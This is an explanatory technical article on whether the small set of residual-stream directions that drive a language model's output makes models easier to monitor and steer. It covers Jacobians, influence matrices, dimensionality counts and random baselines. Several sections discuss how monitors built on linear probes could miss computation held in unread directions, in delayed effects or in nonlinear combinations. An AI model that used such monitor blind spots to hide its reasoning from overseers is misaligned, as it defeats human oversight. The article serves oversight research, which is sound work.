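# Whether low-dimensional influential subspaces make large models easier to monitor and steer

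## What is an influential subspace, and why might its size matter for oversight?

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and uses the result to compute how likely each possible next word is. These numbers are the model's internal state, and the influential subspace is the span of the directions along which a change in that state appreciably changes the output. The state has thousands of dimensions, but on any one input, a change along most directions has very little effect. This interests people who work on oversight, meaning the detection and correction of unwanted behaviour such as deception. If a few dozen directions drive the output, someone who monitors those directions, or changes the state along them, might need to understand only a small part of the model.

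### The residual stream and the Jacobian

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. At the first layer it encodes little more than which token is present, and by the last it contains what the model needs to predict the next token. The number of coordinates in the vector is called the width, written d. It is 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

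A direction is a unit vector in this space. Moving a state h along a direction v by an amount α means replacing h with h + αv. Most directions mix many coordinates.

At the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix turns the state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own vector in this matrix, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the state (Guda, 2026, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so raising every score equally does not change them.

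A change to the state at an earlier layer passes through all the remaining layers before it affects the scores. The Jacobian, J, gives the first-order effect of that change on the scores. It has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per coordinate of the state, and each entry is the rate at which that token's score changes with that coordinate. A small step αv therefore changes the scores by about αJv. At the last layer, J is essentially the unembedding matrix. At earlier layers, J depends on the input, because the layers in between respond differently to different texts.

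Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, call a direction v causally inert if Jv = 0. Few directions in a real model will meet this condition exactly, so researchers have to choose how small an effect they will ignore, and much of the disagreement over the number of influential directions starts with that choice. The linear approximation is fairly accurate. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, pushed the states of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the output changes they calculated from the Jacobian closely matched the ones they observed.

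### Variance and influence

The directions in which the states vary most are not necessarily the important ones. For example, suppose a state has three coordinates, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which vary independently across inputs with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and the output is y = 5x₃.

Principal component analysis, the standard method for summarising data with a few directions, ranks directions by variance. Here it ranks x₁ first, because x₁ accounts for 100 of the 102 units of variance, or 98%. But the Jacobian is the row (0, 0, 5), so moving x₁ by 10 leaves y unchanged, while moving x₃ by 1 changes y by 5. An analyst who keeps only the first principal component retains 98% of the variance but discards the only variable that affects y. Because y depends only on x₃, the influential subspace is the x₃ axis, with one dimension. The cloud of states is also roughly one-dimensional, but it lies mostly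 along x₁, so two analysts could report the same number of dimensions while describing perpendicular lines.

Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance of the model's final state, and that removing the variation along them does not harm its performance. Quemy also pushed the state the same distance along different sets of eight directions and measured how far the output probabilities moved. The eight directions with the most variance moved them by 0.12 nats (a unit of distance between probability distributions), less than eight random directions (0.56) and far less than the eight most influential directions (6.0). Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, ran the opposite test on the middle layers of GPT-2. Keeping only the eight directions with about 95% of the variance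 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, the high-variance and high-influence subspaces roughly coincided. Variance is therefore sometimes a usable guide to influence, but researchers can't tell whether it is without measuring influence separately.

Sensitivity measures how a push along a direction would change the model's output. Salfati multiplies it by variance to measure how much the model's ordinary variation along that direction contributes to the output. In the example, x₃ contributes 25 × 1 = 25 units of variance to y, and the other coordinates contribute none. If x₃ hardly ever varied in normal use, pushing it would still be an excellent way to steer y, but we would learn little from monitoring it.

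### Probes and steering vectors

The two most important tools for this subject, probes and steering vectors, each use a direction. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from the model's internal states. In its usual linear form, it takes the dot product of the state with a learned direction and classifies the property as present when the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. They add a steering vector to the state to change the model's behaviour. They often compute this vector by averaging the states over texts that show a concept and subtracting the average over neutral texts.

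A good probe does not always make a good steering vector, even though both tools use a direction. In the three-coordinate example, suppose x₁ is high when the text is in French and low when it is in English. A probe on x₁ would identify the language almost perfectly, but pushing along x₁ would not change y. Shafran and Geva found a milder version of this in real models. Across 50 concepts, directions from trained linear probes had only about 38% more effect on the output than random directions did, while directions from the difference-of-averages recipe had about 90% more.

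A probe on an inert direction can still be a good detector. But its accuracy depends on a correlation that the model's output does not rely on, so the correlation could disappear without any visible change in behaviour.

### Superposition

The directions discussed so far did not overlap, but researchers suspect that many directions in real models do. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". On a common view, the state is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, which means that reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same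 time.

Interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. Suppose a single dimension stores one feature as positive values and another as negative values. A state of +3 means that the first feature has strength 3, and −3 means the same for the second. The two are confused only when both are active and partly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that recovering the features depends on the type of readout. As the two features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The gap remains with larger numbers of features. A single linear map needs a width that grows almost as k² to recover every combination of k active features, whereas methods that search for a sparse explanation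 need a width roughly proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. This matters for oversight because the probes that need the least compute are linear.

Superposition also makes it easy to confuse a sparse representation, in which few features are active at once, with a low-dimensional one, in which there are few directions in all. If a model of width 4,096 has 10,000 feature directions and each token activates 20 of them, a list of the 20 active features and their values describes each state, but over many texts the states can span all 4,096 dimensions. A monitor that reads a fixed set of 20 directions would miss nearly everything in this model, though it would miss nothing if the model used those same 20 directions every time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's models called the J-space, which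 is built from directions tied to words the model is disposed to produce. About 25 of these directions are active at a time, but the full set outnumbers the dimensions of the residual stream and may span all of it.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it in neurons, the individual units inside the layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both papers concern neurons, and the residual stream may well be different. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that neurons contain superposition but expects something like it in the stream,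 partly because the stream needs compression much more.

### The hopeful argument

The argument that a small influential subspace would help with oversight rests on four premises.

1. A few directions carry most of the influence on the output. This is false if influence spreads over most of the width.
2. People can find those directions. They will fail if their method selects directions that vary a lot, or that correlate with a property, without driving the output.
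3. The directions stay the same across inputs. If each context has its own small set, the sets may add up to a large one.
4. Reading or pushing those directions is enough for oversight. It is not enough if the behaviour of concern takes shape elsewhere in the state and reaches the influential directions too late, or in a form that no probe detects.

The first and third premises are hard to satisfy together. In the three-coordinate example, if y = 5x₃ in one context and y = 5x₂ in another, each context has one influential direction, but there are two across both contexts. A model processes a great many contexts, so the combined number can be much larger than the number in any one. The published figures fit this pattern. Shafran and Geva measured influence context by context and found it concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the width. Sarkar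 and Deka pooled over generic text and estimated that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions matter at one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. That estimate is rough, with an uncertainty interval of 545 to 5,130, whose upper end exceeds the number of dimensions. But Quemy also found that six models needed 70–90% of their width to predict text almost as well as they did at full width.

There is also direct evidence on the third premise. Shafran and Geva compared the directions that best promote the same concept in two different contexts. In early layers, the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Even in later layers, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Quemy reports much more consistency in GPT-2, where a push along one influential direction shifted the scores in much the same way across contexts, with an average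 similarity of 0.84. But Quemy studied the final layer, where the unembedding matrix is the same for every input, so this result is only weak evidence that earlier layers are stable too.

The second premise has a less obvious weakness, which is that the Jacobian can miss variables that affect the output only in combination. Let y = 5x₃ + x₁x₂, and start from a state where x₁ and x₂ are both zero. Changing either x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect on y, so the Jacobian entries for both are zero, but increasing both by 3 adds 9 to y. Random pushes in real models mostly behave as the Jacobian predicts, but that is limited evidence about combinations that training or an adversary has selected.

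### The case for worrying about the rest

On an opposing view, a small influential subspace would make oversight harder. If only a small part of the model's state affects the output, nobody is reading the large remainder, and the model may do much of its computation there. Guda makes the strongest empirical case for this view. In eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda identified a narrow region around the direction of the predicted token. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, this region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, while the rest of the residual stream spans thousands. Yet disturbing the rest once, at an early layer, changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as disturbing the narrow region did.

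In this comparison, the remainder includes almost every dimension, so its total effect can be large even if each direction in it is weak, as Guda notes. Guda also chose most of the narrow region by variance across prompts, without using the Jacobian, so that region may not be the influential subspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the state, but the three-coordinate example shows that a subspace's share of the variance can differ from its share of the influence.

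Computation that never reaches an influential direction cannot affect what the model does, so anything harmful must eventually pass through the influential subspace. This supports the hopeful argument, but how strongly depends on how far ahead influence is measured. Later tokens draw on the states of earlier ones, so a direction with no effect on the next token may decide what the model writes several tokens later. Guda observed such delays after disturbing one group of directions, and Shafran and Geva extend their measure over later positions for the same reason. Counting only effects on the next token keeps the subspace small but misses plans that take effect later, and if every later effect is counted to include them, the subspace may no longer be small.

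## How are influential directions counted?

Researchers count influential directions by building a matrix that records how strongly the output responds along each direction, then reducing that matrix to one number. They have no agreed method for either step. Common definitions can give a count of 1 or nearly 900 for the same matrix.

### The influence matrix

A small push αv changes the scores by about αJv, so the squared size of the change is about α²vᵀJᵀJv. Averaging JᵀJ over many inputs gives the d × d influence matrix, M = E[JᵀJ]. The mean squared change in the scores, divided by α², is then vᵀMv. M has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the influence of that direction. If y = 5x₃, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 25, along x₃. Sarkar and Deka define a layer's "causal dimensionality" as the effective rank of M, although they estimate it indirectly.

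M weights every token in the vocabulary equally, which is a weakness because nearly all tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a model split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one score by ε and lowering the other by ε moves the scores a squared distance of 2ε² and makes one word more likely than the other. The same change to the scores of two very improbable tokens moves them the same distance but hardly changes the prediction.

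Most researchers who want to avoid this problem measure the change in the probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the push changes the probability of token t from pₜ to p′ₜ, the divergence is the sum over tokens of pₜ log(pₜ/p′ₜ), which is zero when nothing has changed. For a small push δ,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

The matrix between the two Jacobians is the Fisher information of the softmax. The whole expression equals half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is ε²/2 in the cup and glass example and close to zero for the two improbable tokens. Raising every score equally produces no variance and therefore no divergence. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) notes that G, usually called the pullback Fisher metric, is a standard construction. Its average over inputs is the output-weighted version of the influence matrix.

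The second derivative of the KL divergence at δ = 0 is exactly JᵀFJ, where J is the Jacobian and F is the Fisher matrix, so computing it requires only first derivatives of the network. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Jacobian Scopes*. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero at δ = 0, so its slope there is zero. The terms for the network's own curvature are all multiplied by that slope, so they vanish. This does not hold for measures with a nonzero slope at δ = 0. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the quadratic formula predicted the KL divergence from the model's original prediction well for pushes of moderate size. It was much worse at predicting the change in loss on one fixed target token, because that loss usually has a slope at the starting point, which affects the loss more than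 the quadratic term does.

The formula is accurate for small pushes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted and measured divergences in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

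The weighting also changes which directions rank highest. In ten open models, Xu altered the final state within the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but moved the prediction several times as much on average. Xu attributes this to the model's leading candidates, which differ from each other largely along these directions. Ranking by the unweighted M would put these directions last. The effect varied widely between documents, and the prediction moved more than under random changes in only 47–68% of them, depending on the model.

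### From a spectrum to a number

The spectrum of an influence matrix is the list of its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Suppose the matrix for a model of width 1,000 has one eigenvalue of 90, nine of 1 and 990 of 0.01, which add up to 90 + 9 + 9.9 = 108.9.

| Count | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 1.5 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the shares λ/Σλ | 4.0 |
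| Threshold count | number of eigenvalues above 1% of the largest | 10 |
| Soft threshold count, α = 1 | Σ λ/(λ + α) | 15 |
| Soft threshold count, α = 0.01 | Σ λ/(λ + α) | 505 |
| Directions for 80% of the total | fewest that reach the share | 1 |
| Directions for 90% of the total | fewest that reach the share | 10 |
| Directions for 95% of the total | fewest that reach the share | 456 |
| Directions for 99% of the total | fewest that reach the share | 892 |

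The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, here 11,859 / 8,109, or about 1.5. Squaring makes the eigenvalue of 90 dominate, so the other 999 barely affect the result. For the effective rank, we divide each eigenvalue by the total and compute the entropy of the resulting shares, −Σ p ln p. The large eigenvalue contributes 0.158, the nine middling ones 0.388 and the 990 tiny ones 0.845. The entropy is therefore 1.39, which gives an effective rank of e^1.39, or about 4. Both measures equal k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so they disagree only when the spectrum is uneven, and real spectra are very uneven.

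The threshold count depends on where the analyst puts the cutoff. Setting the cutoff relative to the largest eigenvalue adds another flaw, because a change in that eigenvalue alone can change the count. If it rose from 90 to 900, the cutoff would rise to 9 and the count would fall from 10 to 1. Picozzi uses a softer count, in which each direction contributes λ/(λ + α), a number between zero and one, and α sets the scale of influence that matters. Mudarisov and colleagues instead count the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the total, and use the four shares in the table. In this example, moving from the loosest share to the strictest raises the count from 1 to 892.

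A single extreme direction can hide the others, so the count depends a good deal on whether researchers remove outliers first. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) points out that a participation ratio computed from activations collapses to 1, whatever the width, when one outlier dimension holds nearly all the energy. Without the eigenvalue of 90, our spectrum would have a participation ratio of 39 and an effective rank of 211.

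The count also depends on whether the singular values are squared. The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, and some software returns the singular values. The same formulas give a participation ratio of about 127 and an effective rank of about 680 when applied to unsquared singular values. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) square the singular values in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, so their counts follow the same convention as the table. Other counts have built-in limits. For example, Guda separates directions into groups and sets the size of one group by rounding a participation ratio and then forcing it to lie between 2 and 12.

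Which of these numbers to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the strongest possible push needs only the top direction, which is about 830 times as influential as the average direction. Someone who wants to monitor the model needs coverage, the share of the total influence that lies in the directions the monitor reads. Two directions, roughly the number that a participation ratio of 1.5 suggests, cover only 84% of the total here, and ten cover 91%. The remaining 9% is spread over so many directions that reading it would take hundreds more.

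### One prompt or many

G and JᵀJ differ from input to input, so an analyst must also decide how to combine results across inputs. A local count uses the spectrum for each input separately and reports a summary such as the median count. A pooled count averages the matrices over many inputs and uses the spectrum of the average.

Suppose that each of 100 prompts has one influential direction, and that these directions are equally strong and perpendicular to one another. Every local count is 1. The pooled matrix has 100 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so its participation ratio and effective rank are both 100. If all the prompts shared the same direction, the pooled count would also be 1. The gap between the local and pooled counts therefore shows how much the influential directions change with context, which readers can't determine from a paper that reports only one of them.

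Pooling also gives some prompts more weight than others. If one of the 100 prompts had an eigenvalue of 100 and the others had 1, that prompt would supply about half of the total, and the pooled participation ratio would fall from 100 to about 4. The KL weighting tends to give the most weight to prompts on which the model is uncertain. When two tokens share all the probability, the weight on the difference between their scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099, about 25 times less, when one token has a probability of 99%. Dividing each matrix by its trace before averaging would weight every prompt equally. Sample size also limits the count, because n prompts that each contribute a single gradient cannot produce a count above n.

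Another procedure is to average the Jacobians first and then take the spectrum, which can give a very different answer. If a push along v raises a score by 1 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero along v, while E[JᵀJ] gives v an influence of 1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show such a mismatch in four open models. They also derive the averaged Jacobian's response along v as the product of three factors: the average size of the effect, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. Gurnee and colleagues built the J-space from an average of this kind, so it is likely to miss directions with strong but context-dependent effects.

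### Combining variance with influence

A direction matters in ordinary use only if states vary along it and the output responds to it, as the three-coordinate example showed. M and G describe the response, and the activation covariance, C, describes the variation. If J is the same for every input, the total variance in the scores produced by variation in the states is, to first order, the trace of CM.

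To find the directions that account for this total, we cannot simply multiply two lists of eigenvalues, because C and M usually have different eigenvectors. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, handle both matrices together. They rescale the states so that every direction in which the states vary has the same variance, dropping the directions with none. Then they rotate to the eigenvectors of the influence matrix as it looks in the rescaled coordinates. The eigenvalues at this point, which are those of C^½MC^½, measure each direction's contribution. (They use the raw second moments of the states, without subtracting the mean, but the procedure is the same.)

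The combined count can be larger or smaller than either separate one. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 and influences of 1 and 100, each matrix alone has a participation ratio of 1.02. But variance times influence is 100 for both coordinates, so the combined count is 2. If states instead vary equally along x₁ and x₂ while the output responds equally to x₂ and x₃, each matrix has a count of 2, but the combined count is 1 because only x₂ both varies and affects the output.

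Combining the matrices also removes a dependence on units. Picozzi points out that we can rewrite a hidden layer in new coordinates and adjust the later layers to compensate without changing any output. Suppose we store 10x₃ in place of x₃ and divide by 10 later. The influence of that coordinate drops from 25 to 0.25 and its variance rises from 1 to 100, but the product is still 25. Such a rewriting changes the eigenvalues of M or G alone, and therefore the counts taken from them, but not the eigenvalues of the combined matrix.

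The product of two averages can also count directions that have no effect. If x₁ varies only in French text and affects the output only in computer code, its average variance and average influence are both positive, but its variation never changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they average the states and the Jacobians as if the two were independent, which is the assumption behind this error. They also report that a follow-up found the method useful on toy models but much less useful on language models. The weaker result may have other causes, but it is a reason to prefer measurements that multiply variation and response on the same input.

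For steering, where the states' own variation does not matter, the count from M or G alone is the relevant one.

### Where first-order measures fail

The quadratic formula is accurate near the starting point, but further away it can overestimate or underestimate the divergence. When the model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", raising one score by 3 and lowering the other by 3 gives a predicted divergence of 4.5 nats. The true value is 2.3, because the probability of the favoured word saturates near one. If the model initially assigns 99% probability to "cup" and the same push favours "glass", the formula predicts 0.18 nats. The true value is 1.55, because the push makes "glass" the more likely word. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, neither the divergence nor its quadratic approximation bounds the other. Steering methods that use the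 formula, such as *FishBack* (2026), therefore use only pushes for which the second-order term dominates. The underestimate is more worrying for oversight, because a direction that looks unimportant while the model is confident may be the one that flips its answer.

To measure effects on later tokens, Ostrow and colleagues define one Jacobian for each lag, from the state at one token position to the final state that many positions later. Averaging these Jacobians over lags favours steady effects, such as the topic of a document, and suppresses those that change sign from token to token. Averaging their squares, as in the influence matrix, would keep both. Fernando and Guitchounts run each layer on the last token without the preceding text, which leaves out every effect that one token has on another.

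Even a full set of lagged Jacobians describes a fixed text. When a model writes, a push can change which token it picks, and every later token may then differ. *Minimally Invasive Steering* approximates the divergence over a whole continuation by evaluating the Fisher matrices on text that the unsteered model would have written. This is reasonable for a gentle push, but if a push changes the first word of an answer from "yes" to "no", the steered and unsteered texts could have little in common.

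### Cheaper substitutes

Computing the influence matrix exactly takes d backward passes through the model for every input, or about 2,300 for Gemma 2 2B. Most researchers therefore use methods that need less computation. In activation patching, they replace one part of the internal state with its value from another run and observe how the output changes, which requires a new run for each part. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the two states in each coordinate by the gradient of some measure of output change with respect to that coordinate. If y = 5x₃ and x₃ is 1 in one run and 3 in the other, the estimate is (3 − 1) × 5 = 10, which is exact because y is linear. The estimate reflects both variation and influence because it combines an actual difference between states with the output's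 sensitivity to that difference.

Attribution scores estimate the effects of some interventions better than others. Sarkar and Deka found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the scores and exact patching, and above 0.95 among the top 5% of scores. But the correlation was only 0.36 with the effect of setting a feature to zero, and 0.19 with the effect of setting it to its average, which was not clearly different from no correlation.

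The features in that experiment came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the residual-stream state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds one direction per feature. Researchers then count the features whose attribution score exceeds a threshold. This count can exceed the rank, which is the number of dimensions the features span. For example, three directions at 120° to one another in a plane count as three features but span only two dimensions. In one series of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Sarkar and Deka counted 28,801 features above the threshold in a space of 2,304 dimensions. They attribute the excess to features that share a direction and to larger dictionaries in which more features were active per token.

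Holding the number of active features fixed reduced the count to 1,427 for a dictionary of about a million features, which is below the width but still a count of features. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, Sarkar and Deka set the threshold to select the top 2%, so the count was necessarily 328. When they replaced the trained encoder with a random one and kept the same decoder, the count rose to 3,040. The dictionary's directions had not changed, so the ninefold increase came from how often the features were active.

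Sarkar and Deka's estimate of about 1,990 influential dimensions is the level at which a curve fitted to feature counts from four dictionary sizes flattens out. They never computed the spectrum of the influence matrix. They prove that the count converges to the number of eigenvalues above some threshold, provided that the dictionary spans the influential subspace, the attribution scores rank features correctly and every feature is sometimes active. But several features can share one direction even under those conditions, and then the count can exceed the number of eigenvalues. In a toy model with 50 known influential directions, their autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs. To convert a feature count into a number of dimensions, an analyst would have to collect the decoder directions of the selected features, weight them by their scores, and compute the spectrum of the result.

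## What would the count be in a random network or in noise?

A low count is evidence about the model only if it differs from the random baseline, the count that noise or an untrained network gives under the same measurement. For example, 1,000 vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction, have a participation ratio of about 800. If an analyst records 1,000 residual-stream states from a model of width 4,096 and also finds a participation ratio of 800, that result is not evidence that the model uses only a fifth of its dimensions.

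### Noise and sample size

Let X be a table of n samples of d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance σ². All d eigenvalues of the true covariance equal σ², so the true participation ratio is d. The sample covariance, XᵀX/n, has a much less even spectrum. When n and d are both large, its non-zero eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. They lie between the edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± √(d/n))²,

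with a density proportional to √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋))/λ. If d is larger than n, the other d − n eigenvalues are zero.

In the example, d/n is 4.096 and its square root is 2.024. With σ² = 1, the edges are 1.024² ≈ 1.05 and 3.024² ≈ 9.1, and 3,096 eigenvalues are zero. The largest eigenvalue is almost nine times the smallest non-zero one, even though the noise has no preferred direction.

The participation ratio falls because its denominator, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, includes terms that pair a sample with itself. This denominator equals the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of samples, divided by n². A sample's dot product with itself is about d, so the self-pairs contribute about d²/n, or 16,777. All the other pairs together contribute only about d, or 4,096. Adding the two contributions gives a denominator of 20,873. The numerator is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues,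 4,096², so the ratio is about 804.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a general rule relating the measured ratio to the true one. If the analyst records every coordinate, as is usual with language models, 1 divided by the measured ratio is about 1/n plus 1 divided by the true ratio, where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, a true ratio of 50 comes out as 48, but a true ratio of 2,000 comes out as 667. Small samples therefore distort high counts much more than low ones, which makes high-dimensional models look more compact than they are. Their corrected estimator leaves out the terms that pair a sample with itself. They tested it on states from Llama 3 for up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave much too low a count, while the corrected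 estimate hardly changed.

Measurement error can also raise the count. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes vectors that are averages over a limited number of contexts, so each has an error spread about equally over all d directions. Suppose d is 4,096, the true signal has variance 100 in each of ten directions, and the error adds a variance of 1 in every direction. The participation ratio then rises from 10 to 245. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between the two sets of averages, because independent errors cancel on average.

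By the same arithmetic, an influence matrix built from 1,000 random gradients would have a participation ratio of about 804 at this width, even if all directions were equally influential.

### The outlier threshold

A common way to separate signal from noise is to count the eigenvalues above the upper edge, λ₊. This misses weak signals. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that a real direction produces an outlier only if it is strong enough. Suppose that the noise has variance 1 and that one direction has a larger total variance, ℓ. The largest sample eigenvalue leaves the bulk of the spectrum only if

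ℓ > 1 + √(d/n).

A direction produces an outlier eigenvalue only if its variance exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at λ₊, as it would with noise alone. With 1,000 samples at width 4,096, the threshold is 3.02 times the noise variance, so a direction with twice the noise variance produces no outlier. That direction would need more than 4,096 samples to produce one. The absence of an outlier is therefore not evidence that there is no structure.

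Directions just above the threshold do produce outliers, but they are estimated poorly. If ℓ is 5, the sample eigenvalue is about 10.1, twice the true variance. The estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.61 with the true one, so a monitor built on that estimate would measure mostly noise.

### Depth alone lowers the count

The Jacobian of a deep network is a product with at least one matrix per layer. As more random matrices are multiplied together, fewer directions dominate the product, even without training. For L independent square Gaussian matrices of large width d, the participation ratio of the product's squared singular values is d/(L + 1). At width 4,096, it is 2,048 for one matrix, 372 for ten and 124 for 32.

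Nonlinear layers make the loss worse. A ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, so its derivative is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) treats these derivatives as independent coin flips, which is a good approximation in wide random networks. Under that approximation, the ratio becomes d/(2L + 1). After 32 layers of an untrained network, it is 63, or 1.5% of the width.

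This happens because each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply from layer to layer. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) builds on a classical theorem that, in a long product of random matrices, each singular value grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If one grows at a rate of 0.1 per layer and another shrinks at the same rate, the first is about 600 times as large as the second after 32 layers.

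Transformers avoid most of this loss because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which otherwise passes through unchanged. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied this in random networks made only of feedforward blocks (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). A block's Jacobian is I + βJ, where J is the Jacobian of the block's own computation, called the branch, and β sets its scale. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, the path around the branch, and it keeps every direction. In networks of width 256 with 48 blocks, the effective rank collapsed when Everett removed the skip connections. With a skip connection around every fourth block only, the rank fell through each group of blocks and partly recovered at each skip. (Everett computes effective rank from unsquared singular values, which gives higher counts than squared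 ones.)

How much rank survives depends on the size of each branch relative to the skip, which depends partly on where the network normalises, or rescales, the state. The now standard Pre-Norm design normalises only the input to each branch. The residual stream grows roughly as the square root of depth while each branch adds about the same amount, so later branches matter less and the rank levels off. The original Post-Norm design rescales the stream after every addition, so the branches keep their relative size and the rank keeps falling. Everett trained both kinds on a small image-classification task. The Pre-Norm networks all started with an effective rank above 20% of the width, and all learned the task. Accuracy dropped towards chance in the Post-Norm networks whose initial rank had collapsed to 1–2% of the width.

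The count also depends on the feedforward width. A feedforward block expands the state from d to m coordinates, applies the nonlinearity and maps the result back to d. ReLU zeroes about half of the m coordinates, so the remaining m/2 can span all d directions only if m is at least 2d. When m is 2d, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the lower edge of the spectrum of the expanding matrix's active rows at zero, so some directions are almost lost. At the usual width of 4d, the edges are about 0.09 and 2.9, so every direction passes through.

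Shafran and Geva found that influence in trained models is concentrated in about 1% of the width. Given these results, 1% would be unremarkable for a plain random network but very low for a Pre-Norm network, so depth alone probably does not explain the finding. But Everett's networks had no attention and Everett used a different count, so settling the question would require measuring an untrained copy of the same model in the same way.

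### Which baseline to use

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it controls for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Number of samples and coordinates | Finite sampling | Unequal scales, related samples, architecture |
| Shuffled entries | The measured values | Extreme values and, in some versions, unequal scales | Architecture |
| Untrained network | Architecture and input text | Depth, skip connections, repeated tokens | Changes in scale and confidence during training |

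Isotropic noise is the easiest baseline to compute, but also the easiest to exceed. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) compares the spectra of hidden activations with the Marchenko–Pastur law and treats the outliers as carriers of causal information. But an outlier is evidence only that a direction has more variance than independent noise would produce, not that it has influence. The tokens in a document are also correlated, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent samples, and the true upper edge of the noise spectrum may be higher than the law predicts.

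The count after shuffling depends on which values are shuffled together. In the three-coordinate example, with variances of 100, 1 and 1, the participation ratio of the states is 1.04. Shuffling the values within each coordinate leaves it at 1.04, so the low count comes from unequal scales, not correlations. Shuffling all the values together gives every coordinate the same variance and raises the count to 3. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, apply this second kind of shuffling to weight matrices. It destroys any pattern across rows and columns, so they expect the resulting eigenvalues to follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Eigenvalues that still lie far above the law's upper edge, which they call correlation traps, come from anomalies in the entries themselves, such as a few huge weights.

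Noise baselines also need a value for σ². *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) takes it from the weight matrix before training. This is a problem if training shrinks the weights overall. Halving their variance halves the true edge, so an edge based on the old variance would be too high and would hide real outliers. Analysts can instead estimate σ² from the trained matrix, but any strong signal inflates the estimate.

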